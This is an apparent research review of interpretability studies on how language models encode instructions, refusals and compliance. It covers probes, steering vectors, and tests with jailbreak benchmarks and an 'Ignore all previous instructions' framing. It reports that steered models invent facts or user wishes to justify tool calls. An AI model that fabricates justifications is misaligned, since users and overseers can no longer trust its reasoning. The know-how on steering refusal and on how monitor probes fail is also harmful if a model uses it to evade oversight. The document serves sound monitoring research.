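Each prompt in these experiments sets a simple task, usually with a one-word answer. An ordinary request might be for a polite email that mentions the date of a meeting and doesn't reveal that the meeting is a surprise party. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) train a system to list all the instructions in such a request from activations the model computes while responding.

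PRISM takes Qwen3.5-9B's layer 16 activations for the last 128 tokens of a response. A learned projection converts them into inputs for a second instance of the same model, which has a small set of extra trained weights and writes a list of instructions. PRISM is trained first on correct lists and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, another model judges the lists, and PRISM is rewarded for each instruction it recovers and penalised for any it invents.

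On 1,000 test prompts of kinds absent from training, PRISM recovers 76.7% of the instructions on average, and 2% of the items it lists are unsupported. The best earlier method recovers 53.6%. When scored by a second judge that was not used in training, PRISM recovers 73.5%. Layer 16 seems to be a good layer to read from. Among simpler versions trained at different layers, coverage is 13% at layer 2, 65% at layer 16 and 49% at layer 31.

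PRISM never receives the prompt, but its inputs still depend on the prompt because the model can attend to it while writing every token. To measure how much this matters, Gressel and colleagues keep the response fixed and recompute the model's activations on it while blocking attention to the prompt. They also ask GPT-5.5 to infer the instructions from the text of the response. The table gives the share of instructions recovered in each case.

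| Type of prompt | PRISM, normal | PRISM, prompt blocked | GPT-5.5, response text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.919 |
| Role, style and format constraints | 0.761 | 0.481 | 0.444 |
| Hidden objectives | 0.646 | 0.328 | 0.461 |
| Instructions planted in documents | 0.685 | 0.412 | 0.536 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.538 | 0.590 |

Without access to the prompt, PRISM does no better on average than GPT-5.5, a strong model, reading the finished text. The comparison is inexact because PRISM never trained on blocked activations and GPT-5.5 is a different model, but much of what PRISM recovers could still be inference from the response. The difference between the first two columns of scores is better evidence that the model keeps drawing the content of its instructions from the prompt as it writes. This difference doesn't show which of those instructions affect what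 the model writes next.

If PRISM reads an instruction's content, it should recover the instruction equally well whether or not the model follows it. The main tests can't show whether it does. The researchers take the correct lists of instructions from the prompts before the model responds, so the lists don't record which instructions the response followed. They also chose hidden and planted instructions that the model does follow.

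Two further tests use requests that the model almost always refuses. It complied with none of 1,500 harmful requests from a benchmark called WildJailbreak, and PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. On DeceptionBench, the model complied in 9 of 300 cases, and PRISM recovered 87.1% of the deceptive instructions. PRISM can therefore recover instructions that the model refuses to follow, which supports the content reading. However, the model often names what it is refusing, and these tests don't compare PRISM with a reader given only the text. Refusing a request also differs from trying to write ten lines and writing eleven. Gressel and colleagues propose labelling each instruction as followed, refused or ignored. Researchers could then compare coverage between constraints that the model kept and those it broke by accident.

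### Quoted, negated and redirected instructions

Suppose a user asks a model to translate "Never mention salmon" into French. The model should encode the quoted sentence's wording and meaning, because a good translation needs both. But the user isn't asking the model to obey the sentence, so the model should translate it and be free to write "saumon". A probe that responds as strongly to this prompt as to a real ban on salmon may be detecting the meaning correctly, but a monitor can't use it to determine which instructions are in force.

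None of the experiments above includes this case. The nearest evidence is in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), which compares a Llama model's activations for 300 texts from a collection of instructions and 300 texts from users. The two groups partly separate in the middle layers, but the separation doesn't last to the output layers. Because the groups consist of different texts, topic or style might explain the result. Comparing the same sentence inside and outside quotation marks would avoid that problem.

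Negated instructions have had more attention. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) train probes to detect concepts in a Llama model, then apply them to prompts that mention a concept, forbid it or leave it out. At the last token, the probes score a forbidden concept up to 0.28 higher than an absent one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference peaks in layer 3 and shrinks in later layers, while concepts that are only mentioned keep their high scores. Averaged over all tokens, the difference reaches 0.63 and persists through nearly the whole model. That average presumably includes the forbidden word itself, but the scores also rise when the prompt describes the forbidden concept without naming it.

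These probes recover the topic of the prohibition. "Mention knives" and "don't mention knives" are both about knives, and a probe that responds to both has recovered only the content they share. To show that the model represents the prohibition, a probe would have to distinguish such pairs of sentences, even for concepts that were not in the probe's training data.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tell nine models not to mention a word, add a stretch of other text, and measure the word's probability. In most of the models, the word is more probable soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text, though GPT-OSS-20B shows little or no such rise. By disabling attention heads one at a time, the researchers find that about 30% of the heads lower the forbidden word's probability and 27% raise it.

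This rise could come from the models having seen the forbidden word recently rather than from misreading "do not", because the comparison prompts leave out the whole instruction, including that word. Prompts that say "do mention" would separate the two explanations. The wording of a negated instruction contains the word that the operation has to keep out, so a head that makes "salmon" more likely after "never mention salmon" may be responding to the wording while other heads carry out the instruction.

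An instruction can also be for someone else to carry out, as in "Write to Maria and ask her to list ten fish." The model should write a message and list no fish. A representation of the content has to include who is to act, or it won't distinguish this prompt from a direct request for the list. The OLMo-2 probe could not have learned the difference, because every instruction in its training data was for the model to carry out. PRISM could express it by listing "ask Maria to list ten fish" and not "list ten fish", but Gressel and colleagues don't score the addressee separately. A direct test would keep the words "list ten fish" the same, change only who should list them, and check whether the probe's output changes.

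## Representing whether the model will comply

PRISM could list most of the harmful instructions that its model refused to carry out, so recovering an instruction from activations doesn't show whether the model will follow it. Some probes do predict compliance, but they could be detecting any of four things, only one of which is an intent to comply.

### Four sources of a good forecast

Suppose a probe reads the activation at the end of the fish prompt and predicts fairly well which lists will have ten fish and no salmon. It may be reading:

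- The difficulty of the request. Nearly every model finds ten fish easier than two hundred. This is a fact about the prompt, so a probe that reads it has recovered part of the content.
- The model's competence. A model that knows the names of only eight fish will fail at ten, whatever it sets out to do.
- Compliance propensity. An activation could track this probability without tracking what produces it.
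- An intent to comply, which would help to produce the compliance as well as forecast it.

Let q be the probability that the model sets out to follow the instruction, k the probability that it succeeds when it does, and b the probability that the response satisfies the instruction anyway when it doesn't. Then the propensity is

p = qk + (1 − q)b

A propensity of 0.7 could belong to a model that always tries to comply and succeeds 70% of the time (q = 1, k = 0.7), one that tries in 70% of runs and never fails when it does (q = 0.7, k = 1, b = 0), or one that ignores the instruction and leaves salmon out by luck (q = 0, b = 0.7). Difficulty affects propensity mostly by lowering k, and it does so for many models at once. A researcher who labels runs only by outcome gives all three models the same labels. The "instruction-following dimension" that Heo and colleagues reported in 2024 came from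 labels of this kind.

### Knowing the answer and giving a different one

Researchers can hold part of a model's competence fixed by giving it the same input with two different instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) does this with five Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The standard instruction is to give the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the true sentiment of a text, or the answer to an arithmetic problem. The non-standard instruction is to give an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment, or twice the answer.

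Their failure rate covers only the items a model gets right under the standard instruction. It is the share of those on which the model repeats its correct answer after being told to give a different one. The table shows averages over three wordings, for one reading-comprehension dataset and one sentiment dataset.

| Model size | Reading: standard accuracy | Reading: failure rate | Sentiment: standard accuracy | Sentiment: failure rate |
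|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2% | 95.7% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| 2B | 81.1% | 98.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| 4B | 90.6% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 29.5% |
| 9B | 92.8% | 25.1% | 89.3% | 20.0% |
| 27B | 95.0% | 4.2% | 90.2% | 2.7% |

As model size increases, accuracy on sentiment barely changes while the failure rate falls from 96% to 3%. But larger models don't always do better. On one arithmetic dataset, the 27B model solves 97% of the problems but returns the undoubled answer to 18% of those it can solve, against 5% for the 9B model. Rewording the instruction can also take the 9B model from mostly complying to mostly failing on financial news, where its failure rate averages 57% with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings.

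The small models may be trying to follow the non-standard instruction and failing, since it requires more than knowing the right answer. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the researchers compare the scores of the permitted answers at the first token, with the models' thinking mode switched off. In the sentiment task, a model therefore has to work out the true sentiment and reverse it before it writes anything. A small model that tries to do this but can't complete both steps would produce the same results as one that ignores the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measures identify when models fail but not why.

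The experiment's paired prompts would be a good check on a compliance probe, although the experiment itself reads no activations. In the smallest model, knowing the right answer is associated with compliance under the standard instruction and with failure under the other. A probe that had learned to detect whether the model knows the answer would therefore predict compliance well under the standard instruction and predict the opposite of what happens under the other.

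### Three tests for an intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), distinguishes intentions from desires by their role in planning. Someone who would like to be in Leeds on Friday, and would also like to stay at home, still has to choose. Once she intends to go, the question is settled. The intention persists unless she has a reason to reconsider, and it guides her further plans, because she now has to find a train and turn down invitations for that day.

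Each of these features suggests a test on a language model. If an activation settles whether the model will comply, then regenerating the rest of the response from the same point should nearly always give the same outcome. If the state persists, it should continue to apply as the response grows, and small disturbances shouldn't undo it. If it guides the response, changing it should change the later steps so that they lead to the new outcome.

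A probe's accuracy shows only that the model's internal state predicts whether it will comply. Evidence that the outcome is settled and stays settled would show commitment, and evidence that the state shapes the steps between it and the outcome would show that it guides the model's behavior.

### The most that a probe can read from a prompt

A probe that reads only the prompt gives every run of that prompt the same score, so its AUROC cannot reach 1 if sampled decoding leads the model to comply in some runs and not in others.

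If a model follows each prompt in a set exactly 70% of the time, its successes and failures are spread across the prompts in the same proportions, so both groups have the same distribution of probe scores. A random success is then as likely to score below a random failure as above it. Any probe, however complex, therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, apart from chance variation in a small test set.

If the prompts differ in propensity, a probe can do better, and we can work out by how much. Draw two prompts at random, with propensities p and p′, and run each once. The pair counts towards the AUROC only if one run complies and the other fails. The first complies and the second fails with probability p(1 − p′), and the reverse happens with probability p′(1 − p). These differ by p − p′, so the best a probe can do is to rank the prompts by propensity. Its correct rankings then exceed its wrong ones by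 E|p − p′|, the average gap between two prompts. With a mean propensity of m, the pairs that count make up 2m(1 − m) of the total, which gives

highest possible AUROC = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4m(1 − m))

If the model complies with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, its mean compliance rate is 0.7 and the highest AUROC a probe can reach is 0.74. If it always complies on 70% of the prompts and never on the rest, the mean is the same but the maximum AUROC is 1. A high AUROC therefore requires prompts that differ widely in how likely the model is to comply. The same probe would score lower on a set of borderline prompts, even if it read activations just as well.

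The argument also applies partway through a response, when the propensity to comply depends on both the prompt and the tokens so far. Each sampled token can raise or lower that propensity, so a probe applied later can have a higher ceiling. Greedy decoding removes the ceiling in principle, because every propensity is then 0 or 1.

A similar limit affects models that forecast their own behaviour. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The study used 300 requests, each with two paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour with 98.8% accuracy on requests it consistently answered, but only 77.8% on those it usually answered and sometimes refused. For GPT-5.2, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 66.0%.

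Each request has three versions, and a request that is "sometimes refused" is usually refused in only one of them. For such a request, a forecaster that gives all three versions the same answer can be right at most two times in three, which is almost exactly GPT-5.2's score. Claude's higher score could mean that its forecasts respond to the wording as well as the request. Gondil makes the related point that variable behaviour is harder to predict even with good self-knowledge. He also reports that almost no request has a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that true ambiguity is rare. However, three versions can only give rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so most truly ambiguous requests would not show up in this design.

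### Predicting the whole response

Some researchers describe what a prompt probe can read as a plan. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train small neural networks on the prompt activations of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a worked solution
- which of four animals enters a story
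- which of five answers the model picks after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question will be right
- whether its verdict on a statement will match the facts

They use greedy decoding, so the ceiling doesn't apply. For sampled responses, they suggest averaging each property over several samples or predicting its distribution. Either method would make the target a propensity.

The probes beat random guessing on all six properties, even on prompts from a different dataset. But several of these properties depend heavily on the prompt. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about a capital city. The number of steps in a solution reflects the problem's difficulty, and whether the answer will be right reflects the model's competence. The best candidate for a choice the prompt leaves open is the animal, as when the model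 adds "a chatty parrot" to a story about a car. But some opening sentences make some animals more likely, so a probe could beat random guessing using only information about the opening sentence.

To get more training examples, the researchers cut responses off a few tokens before the animal or answer appears and read the activations there. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from activations that already reflect most of the response.

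In a further test, chat models estimate the length of their answer before they write it. Their estimates are far less accurate than the probes' predictions, so information that a probe can decode may not be available to the model for this purpose. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that the activations predict attributes of the response, but Dong and colleagues leave open whether the activations also influence it.

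### Refusals that seem settled before the thinking starts

Reasoning models write out their thinking before their final answer. If an intent to comply or refuse were already in place before the thinking began, the thinking might make little difference to the outcome. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tests this on four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. Four safety classifiers vote on whether each final answer is a refusal.

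A linear probe on the activation at the first thinking token predicts the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A control probe trained only on the identity of that token stays close to chance in three models and reaches about 0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B, so the first probe uses more than the token's identity. But the control doesn't rule out that the first probe is detecting whether a request looks harmful, and a classifier given only the prompt might do nearly as well. The signal is weak through most of the user's message and rises sharply near the end. We would expect this if the model were reaching a decision there, but also if it simply needed the whole request to judge what the user wants.

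The researchers then test how settled the outcome is at different points in the thinking. They sample eight passages of thinking for each prompt, cut each one off at various points and generate eight final answers from each point. If q is now the share of those answers that refuse, 4q(1 − q) measures how much they vary, from 0 when all eight agree to 1 when they split evenly. The average is already below 0.2 after a fifth of the thinking. It would be 0.2 if about 95% of the answers from every point agreed.

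This is some evidence of commitment, but it doesn't show that the model became committed during the early thinking. A model that refuses a request in every run will also refuse from every cut-off point, whether or not the thinking before that point had any effect. The informative prompts are those where different passages of thinking lead to different answers, and the average mixes them with prompts that always get the same outcome.

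Turning on thinking changes the majority outcome for 3 to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The written thinking sometimes swings from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Between 71 and 92% of these swings have no significant effect on the final answer, and about three quarters happen when at least 95% of answers generated from that point already agree. A sentence such as "Wait, maybe I can help with this" therefore often doesn't mean that the outcome is still open.

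Ri and colleagues show that an early activation predicts whether the model will comply, and that for many prompts the model is already committed after writing a little of its thinking. They never change the activation, so they don't show that it guides what the model writes next.

### Steering the decision to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) give their two main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a request and a list of tools, such as a function that looks up the weather. The model then either calls a tool or doesn't. A linear probe on the activation just before the model starts thinking predicts whether it will call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks. But the decision depends heavily on the prompt, since a request for music shouldn't lead to a call if no music player is listed, so the probe may be detecting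 whether the list includes a suitable tool.

The steering vector is the difference between the average activations before "call" and "no call" responses. On one benchmark, adding the vector at the highest strength makes Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases where the model originally didn't. Subtracting the vector stops 49% of the calls the model originally made. The rates for GLM-Z1-9B are lower on that benchmark, at 21% and 11%, but they reach 79% and 58% on the other benchmark at a higher strength. An unrelated vector of similar size changes no decisions, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

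The model's written reasoning changes to fit the new decision. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't. With the vector added, it reasons that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning. They agreed on 58 cases in which the model switched to a tool call, and in 53 of these the steered model had invented facts or user wishes to support the call.

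This doesn't show that the apparent guidance comes from the state before the thinking, because the researchers add the vector while the model reads the prompt and at every token it writes, including throughout the reasoning. With thinking switched off, the same vector changes only 29% and 18% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on the first benchmark, possibly because the model writes fewer tokens under its influence. Adding the vector only before the thinking would isolate the effect of the early state.

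The model's apparent decision about whether to comply sometimes changes during the thinking. The probe's reading before the thinking agrees with its reading at the end in a little over 80% of cases.

In all three of these studies, the outcome is easier to read at the start and end of the text than in between. Dong and colleagues apply their existing probes at later positions, so the dip they find may only reflect a change in how the information is encoded. Esakkiraja and colleagues train a new probe for each position and still find a dip about 5% of the way through the thinking. Even that dip does not rule out persistence, because a model can attend to earlier positions at every step. A decision recorded at the end of the prompt could therefore keep affecting the output without appearing in each later activation. Testing persistence would require blocking the model's access to that earlier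 record and checking whether the outcome changes.

### A word chosen in advance

The clearest evidence of guidance comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, components that respond to particular concepts. Features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They were active again partway through the line, where they helped produce the word "like" in a comparison that would end with "rabbit".

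When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit another rhyme, "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

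These features shape the words before the final token as well as raising that token's score. The model reaches the chosen word through different sentences, depending on the poem, which is close to what Ward requires of a directive representation. The experiment therefore shows guidance, and some commitment, since the features are active at the line break and again later. But the model chose a word, and the experiment doesn't establish a similar state for whether to follow an instruction. The "green" lines don't rhyme with "light", so the state that fixes the last word can evidently override the aim of rhyming.

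### Whether the model meant to say it

A model might also use a record of its earlier state to judge whether it intended what it wrote. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests this on Claude models. The model reads a sentence and has to name the word that comes to mind, but Lindsey fills in an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When he then asks whether the model meant to say it, the model typically replies that it was an accident.

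In another condition, he adds a vector for "bread" to the activations before the supplied answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowns the answer less often, and sometimes invents a reason why bread came to mind. Adding the vector later, during the question about intention, doesn't have a similar effect. The model's judgement must therefore depend partly on activations from before the answer, not only on whether "bread" fits the text.

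In Bratman's terms, this is neither commitment nor guidance, since Lindsey chose the word and no earlier state could have produced it. The experiment shows that the model can use an earlier activation as evidence about what it was going to say. However, the added vector represents the concept of bread, not a decision to say "bread". It may be enough for the model that the concept was already active when the answer appeared. Lindsey also stresses that such introspective abilities are unreliable and depend heavily on context.

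### Which of two instructions will win

Conflicting instructions are a more direct way to study compliance, because the model can't follow both. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a data format) and to answer in plain English. They placed one instruction in the system message, where developers put their rules, and the other in the user's message, and also tested each pair with the positions swapped. They combined the pairs with 50 tasks and various framings, including one in which the user begins "Ignore all previous instructions."

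This design largely rules out competence as an explanation. All eight models follow either kind of instruction at least 94% of the time on average when it is given alone. When the two conflict, the share of responses that follow the system message ranges from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. To measure the effect of the system message itself, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B gives the developer's instruction more weight when it is in the system message, while Llama-3.1-8B gives it less.

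They then train probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last prompt token, with equal numbers of each outcome. The best probe reaches 97% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) in predicting which instruction the model will follow. Guessing would give 50%, but the researchers use a stronger baseline, a classifier given only the instruction pair, the two framings and which message contains each instruction. This classifier reaches 80%, so the activations seem to add 17 points.

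That gap probably overstates what the activations add. The baseline gives each of these facts a separate weight, so it can only add up their effects. Suppose a model follows plain-English instructions over JSON ones wherever they appear. It then follows the system message when that message specifies plain English, but not when it specifies JSON. Predicting this requires considering the pair of instructions and their arrangement together, which the baseline can't do. A probe could predict it by detecting which instruction is where, but that is information about content. The baseline also ignores the task. A fairer one would use the model's measured compliance rate for each exact combination of instructions, arrangement and task.

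Results from two other models add to the doubt. The best probe on Qwen2.5-7B reaches 95% accuracy, but it reads the last token of the response, when the model has already followed one instruction or the other, so the result isn't a forecast. The best probe on gpt-oss-20b reaches 93%, reading the first token of the response. When the researchers train and test a probe on the same category of instruction, average accuracy is only 68% in Qwen2.5-7B and 65% in gpt-oss-20b. When they test it on a different category, accuracy falls to 50% and 56%. A general signal that the system message takes priority should transfer between categories much better.

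The steering experiment uses Llama-3.1-8B and four of the pairs: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". The researchers train a separate probe for each pair at layer 12, average the four directions, and add the average while the model writes. They exclude broken output, such as endless repetition, because it can pass a formatting check by accident. Among the remaining responses, the share that follows the system message rises from 0.132 to 0.530.

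Compliance with the system message rises above 0.65 in six of the eight cases, which cover both arrangements of each pair. For lists and greetings, it does so whichever instruction the system message contains. The same vector increases the use of either bullets or numbers, depending on which the developer asks for, so it can't just be pushing towards one format.

For JSON and tense, the vector works in only one arrangement. Compliance reaches 0.85 when the system message specifies plain English but stays near zero when it specifies JSON, so the vector may only be pushing the model away from JSON. Some of the measured successes are also doubtful. At a lower strength, one response to a user who wanted to save money avoided the forbidden past tense by switching to the future ("You will not be able to find any practical ways"). The checker counted it as present tense because it had few past-tense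 verbs.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues show that one model's compliance can be predicted at the end of the prompt, and that adding a vector changes which instruction the model follows in most of the cases tested. Because they add the vector throughout the response, they don't show that the choice was fixed before the model began writing. The results for lists and greetings are the best evidence here for a state that favours one source of instructions regardless of their content. To count as an intent to comply with the developer, that state should also work for pairs of instructions that weren't used to build the vector, but the steering tests include no such pairs.

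## Instructions that are understood and not followed

People sometimes fail to follow an instruction that they understand and remember. The psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues call this goal neglect. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes it as a failure in which people can state a rule but make no attempt to follow it. Similar failures in language models would count against the argument that encoding an instruction and being disposed to follow it are the same state.

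### Goal neglect in people

In Duncan's test for goal neglect, people see pairs of letters and digits in quick succession. *Binet's Error*, a paper on theories of intelligence, gives typical instructions: report letters only from the right-hand side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a certain cue appears. Participants often fail to follow these instructions, even though the experimenters check strictly that they understand and remember them. Researchers designed the test for patients with frontal lobe damage, but found the same failures in the general population.

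Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) report in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* that these failures depend on the complexity of the whole set of instructions, not on how much a person has to do at any one moment. According to *Inattention and task switching performance*, Duncan's explanation is that people build a model of the task from all the relevant facts and rules, which then compete for limited space.

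Psychologists often divide instruction following into stages. *On the Assimilation of Instructions* (Liefooghe and Verbruggen, 2019) describes how a person forms a model of the task and then implements it, which makes the instructed responses so accessible that they can occur almost by reflex. A 2017 review by Marcel Brass and colleagues likewise separates knowing a new instruction from carrying it out.

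*Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, a brain-imaging study, started from roughly the hypothesis that people neglect rules because they store them badly. If so, harder sets of rules should produce weaker rule-specific patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex. The patterns were no weaker, and if anything slightly stronger. The researchers suggest that people may have retrieved the right rules and failed to implement them. But this is a null result, and comparing easy and hard conditions doesn't show what the activity was like on the trials where people made errors.

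A language model's ability to state a rule is weaker evidence that it represents the rule than the same ability is in a person. A person who recites a rule must have remembered it, but a model can copy "never mention salmon" from the prompt, which it can still read. If a model puts salmon in a list and then correctly reports the ban, it may not have been using any representation of the ban while it wrote the list, so evidence that it was has to come from its activations.

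### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model that refuses a harmful request has usually understood it, so refusals are useful for studying how models represent an instruction's content without complying. In 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reported that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal, and researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested that assumption on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025).

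The researchers read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens. The model has seen the entire request by the first position, and the template tokens are the same for every request. Any difference between the two positions therefore comes from what the model does with the request, not from new information about it.

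Models accept most harmless instructions and refuse most harmful ones, so it is hard to tell whether an activation reflects harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether the activation for each was closer to those for typical refused harmful instructions or typical accepted harmless ones.

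At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it refused lay closer to the other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, these exceptions grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. The researchers also checked several neighbouring positions, but both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the end of the instruction.

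Zhao and colleagues point out that the later activation might also encode harmfulness, but inaccurately. If a model misjudged a harmless request as harmful, it would refuse the request, and the misjudgement would place the activation near those of harmful requests. The researchers needed to intervene to decide between these explanations.

"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" computes a harmfulness vector from the model's activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions, and a refusal vector from its activations at the end of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which means they are nearly perpendicular. But adding either vector makes the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show how the vectors differ.

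The researchers therefore asked the models to judge a request during steering. They described what the user wanted, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When a request was harmful, the correct answer was therefore the kind of word that normally begins a helpful answer rather than a refusal. The table shows the typical answers Zhao and colleagues report.

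| Request | No steering | Harmfulness vector | Refusal vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (vector added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (vector subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness vector changes the answer in both cases. When the request is harmless, adding the vector makes the model answer with an affirmative word, so it can't just be making refusal words more likely. This is good evidence that the vector affects how the model assesses the request, which is part of the content reading.

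The results for the refusal vector are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the "No" for harmless requests as a sign that the model's judgement hasn't changed. But the vector also produces "No" for harmful requests, where an unchanged judgement should give "Certainly". They suggest that the vector directly makes words that express refusal more likely, which would explain both results. If so, the "No" isn't evidence of the model's judgement in either case. Asking for a neutral label, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, would give a clearer answer.

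It is also uncertain whether the refusal vector represents a decision to decline. One reader of the study objected that a model that answers "No" to a question has answered it rather than refused to. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the vector may elicit refusal words in a shallow way. If the prompt didn't prescribe two answers, they would expect the model to sometimes decline and sometimes write something like "No". Ward would use the term "trigger" for a state that only makes certain words more likely. The refusal vector does a little more, since it produces an apology in one context and a bare "No" in another, but it falls short of a state that keeps a goal fixed while the behaviour varies.

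Later studies support the separation but find weaker and less uniform effects. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), steering along the harmfulness direction reverses 33% of one Qwen model's judgements and 23% of a Llama model's. Across the four models it compares, refusal depends on harmfulness in two, with causal evidence for only one, and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth is unclear. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model and finds nearly the same harmfulness direction in English and several Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal is almost at right angles to that direction in every layer. The effect of adding the harmfulness vector once, at layer 10, fades before the output.

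*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even if it didn't recognise the request as harmful, and that this recognition doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. The paper derives its measure by comparing activations from harmful and harmless responses, so the measure may partly track the topic of the text. Either way, the model has information about the content that doesn't determine what it does.

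This is strong evidence against the single-state argument, at least for refusals. The refusal vector stops models from following many harmless instructions, but the experiments test only whether the model still classifies a request as harmless, not whether probes can still recover the instruction's content. A model could classify the request correctly even if it no longer represented either "ten" or "fish". PRISM partly fills this gap by recovering harmful instructions that its model refused, which shows that much of the content survives when a model refuses without steering.

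A defender of the single-state view could answer that refusal is a special case. Developers train models to refuse, so a refusing model is doing what its developers want, and ordinary instructions might still work as the argument describes. The directions do look like products of a specially trained decision. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk while the refusal directions are more consistent, which we would expect if many different contents fed into one decision.

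Zhao and colleagues also examined models after further training had reversed their refusals, and found that the internal signals of harmfulness and refusal had changed little. The stable harmfulness signal fits the idea that harmfulness and refusal are separate states. But if the refusal signal determined whether the model complied, it should have changed when the behaviour did. In the retrained models, at least, it may only indicate that a request is of a kind the model used to refuse.

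### Forbidden words

A model that uses a forbidden word fails at something its developers trained it to do, so this failure is closer to goal neglect than a refusal is. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies such failures in Qwen2.5-7B with 2,500 prompts that each have one natural answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". The model must answer in one word, and is sometimes told not to use the natural answer. Rana measures the probability of that answer without the ban (P₀) and with it (P₁).

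Bans fail most often on words that were already very probable. Across 40,000 sampled answers, the model used the forbidden word 5% of the time when the word's initial probability (P₀) was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was at least 0.8.

Naming a forbidden word can make it more likely to appear, as Mann and colleagues also found, but this explains only a minority of the failures. With greedy decoding, the model broke the ban on 624 prompts. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures, compared with 13% of the prompts where the ban worked. In 40% of the failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the word. In the remaining 33%, the ban made little difference to the probability.

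When P₀ was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Rana notes that the definitions explain part of this gap, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the model still chooses the forbidden word.

The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so overlooking the negation doesn't explain the failures. An earlier version of the paper didn't report how often the signs it linked to failure also appeared in successes. Rana reran all the experiments to correct this and several other errors.

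Successes and failures diverge in the last six of the model's 28 layers. There, the feed-forward networks push towards the forbidden word in both cases, but more strongly in failures, where attention also pushes against it less. To test whether these layers matter, Rana copies activations at the answer position from a run without the ban into a run with it. In successes, this restores up to 0.38 of the forbidden word's probability. The largest effect comes from the final layer, where patching replaces the model's whole prediction, so it only measures the difference between the two runs. In the layers just before the last two, the effects are at most 0.07.

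In failures, the same patching lowers the word's probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had been raising it. But the patching sample gives equal weight to each range of P₀, so only about a fifth of its failures have a P₀ of at least 0.8, compared with 70% of all failures. The sample therefore overrepresents initially improbable words, which are the ones a ban tends to promote.

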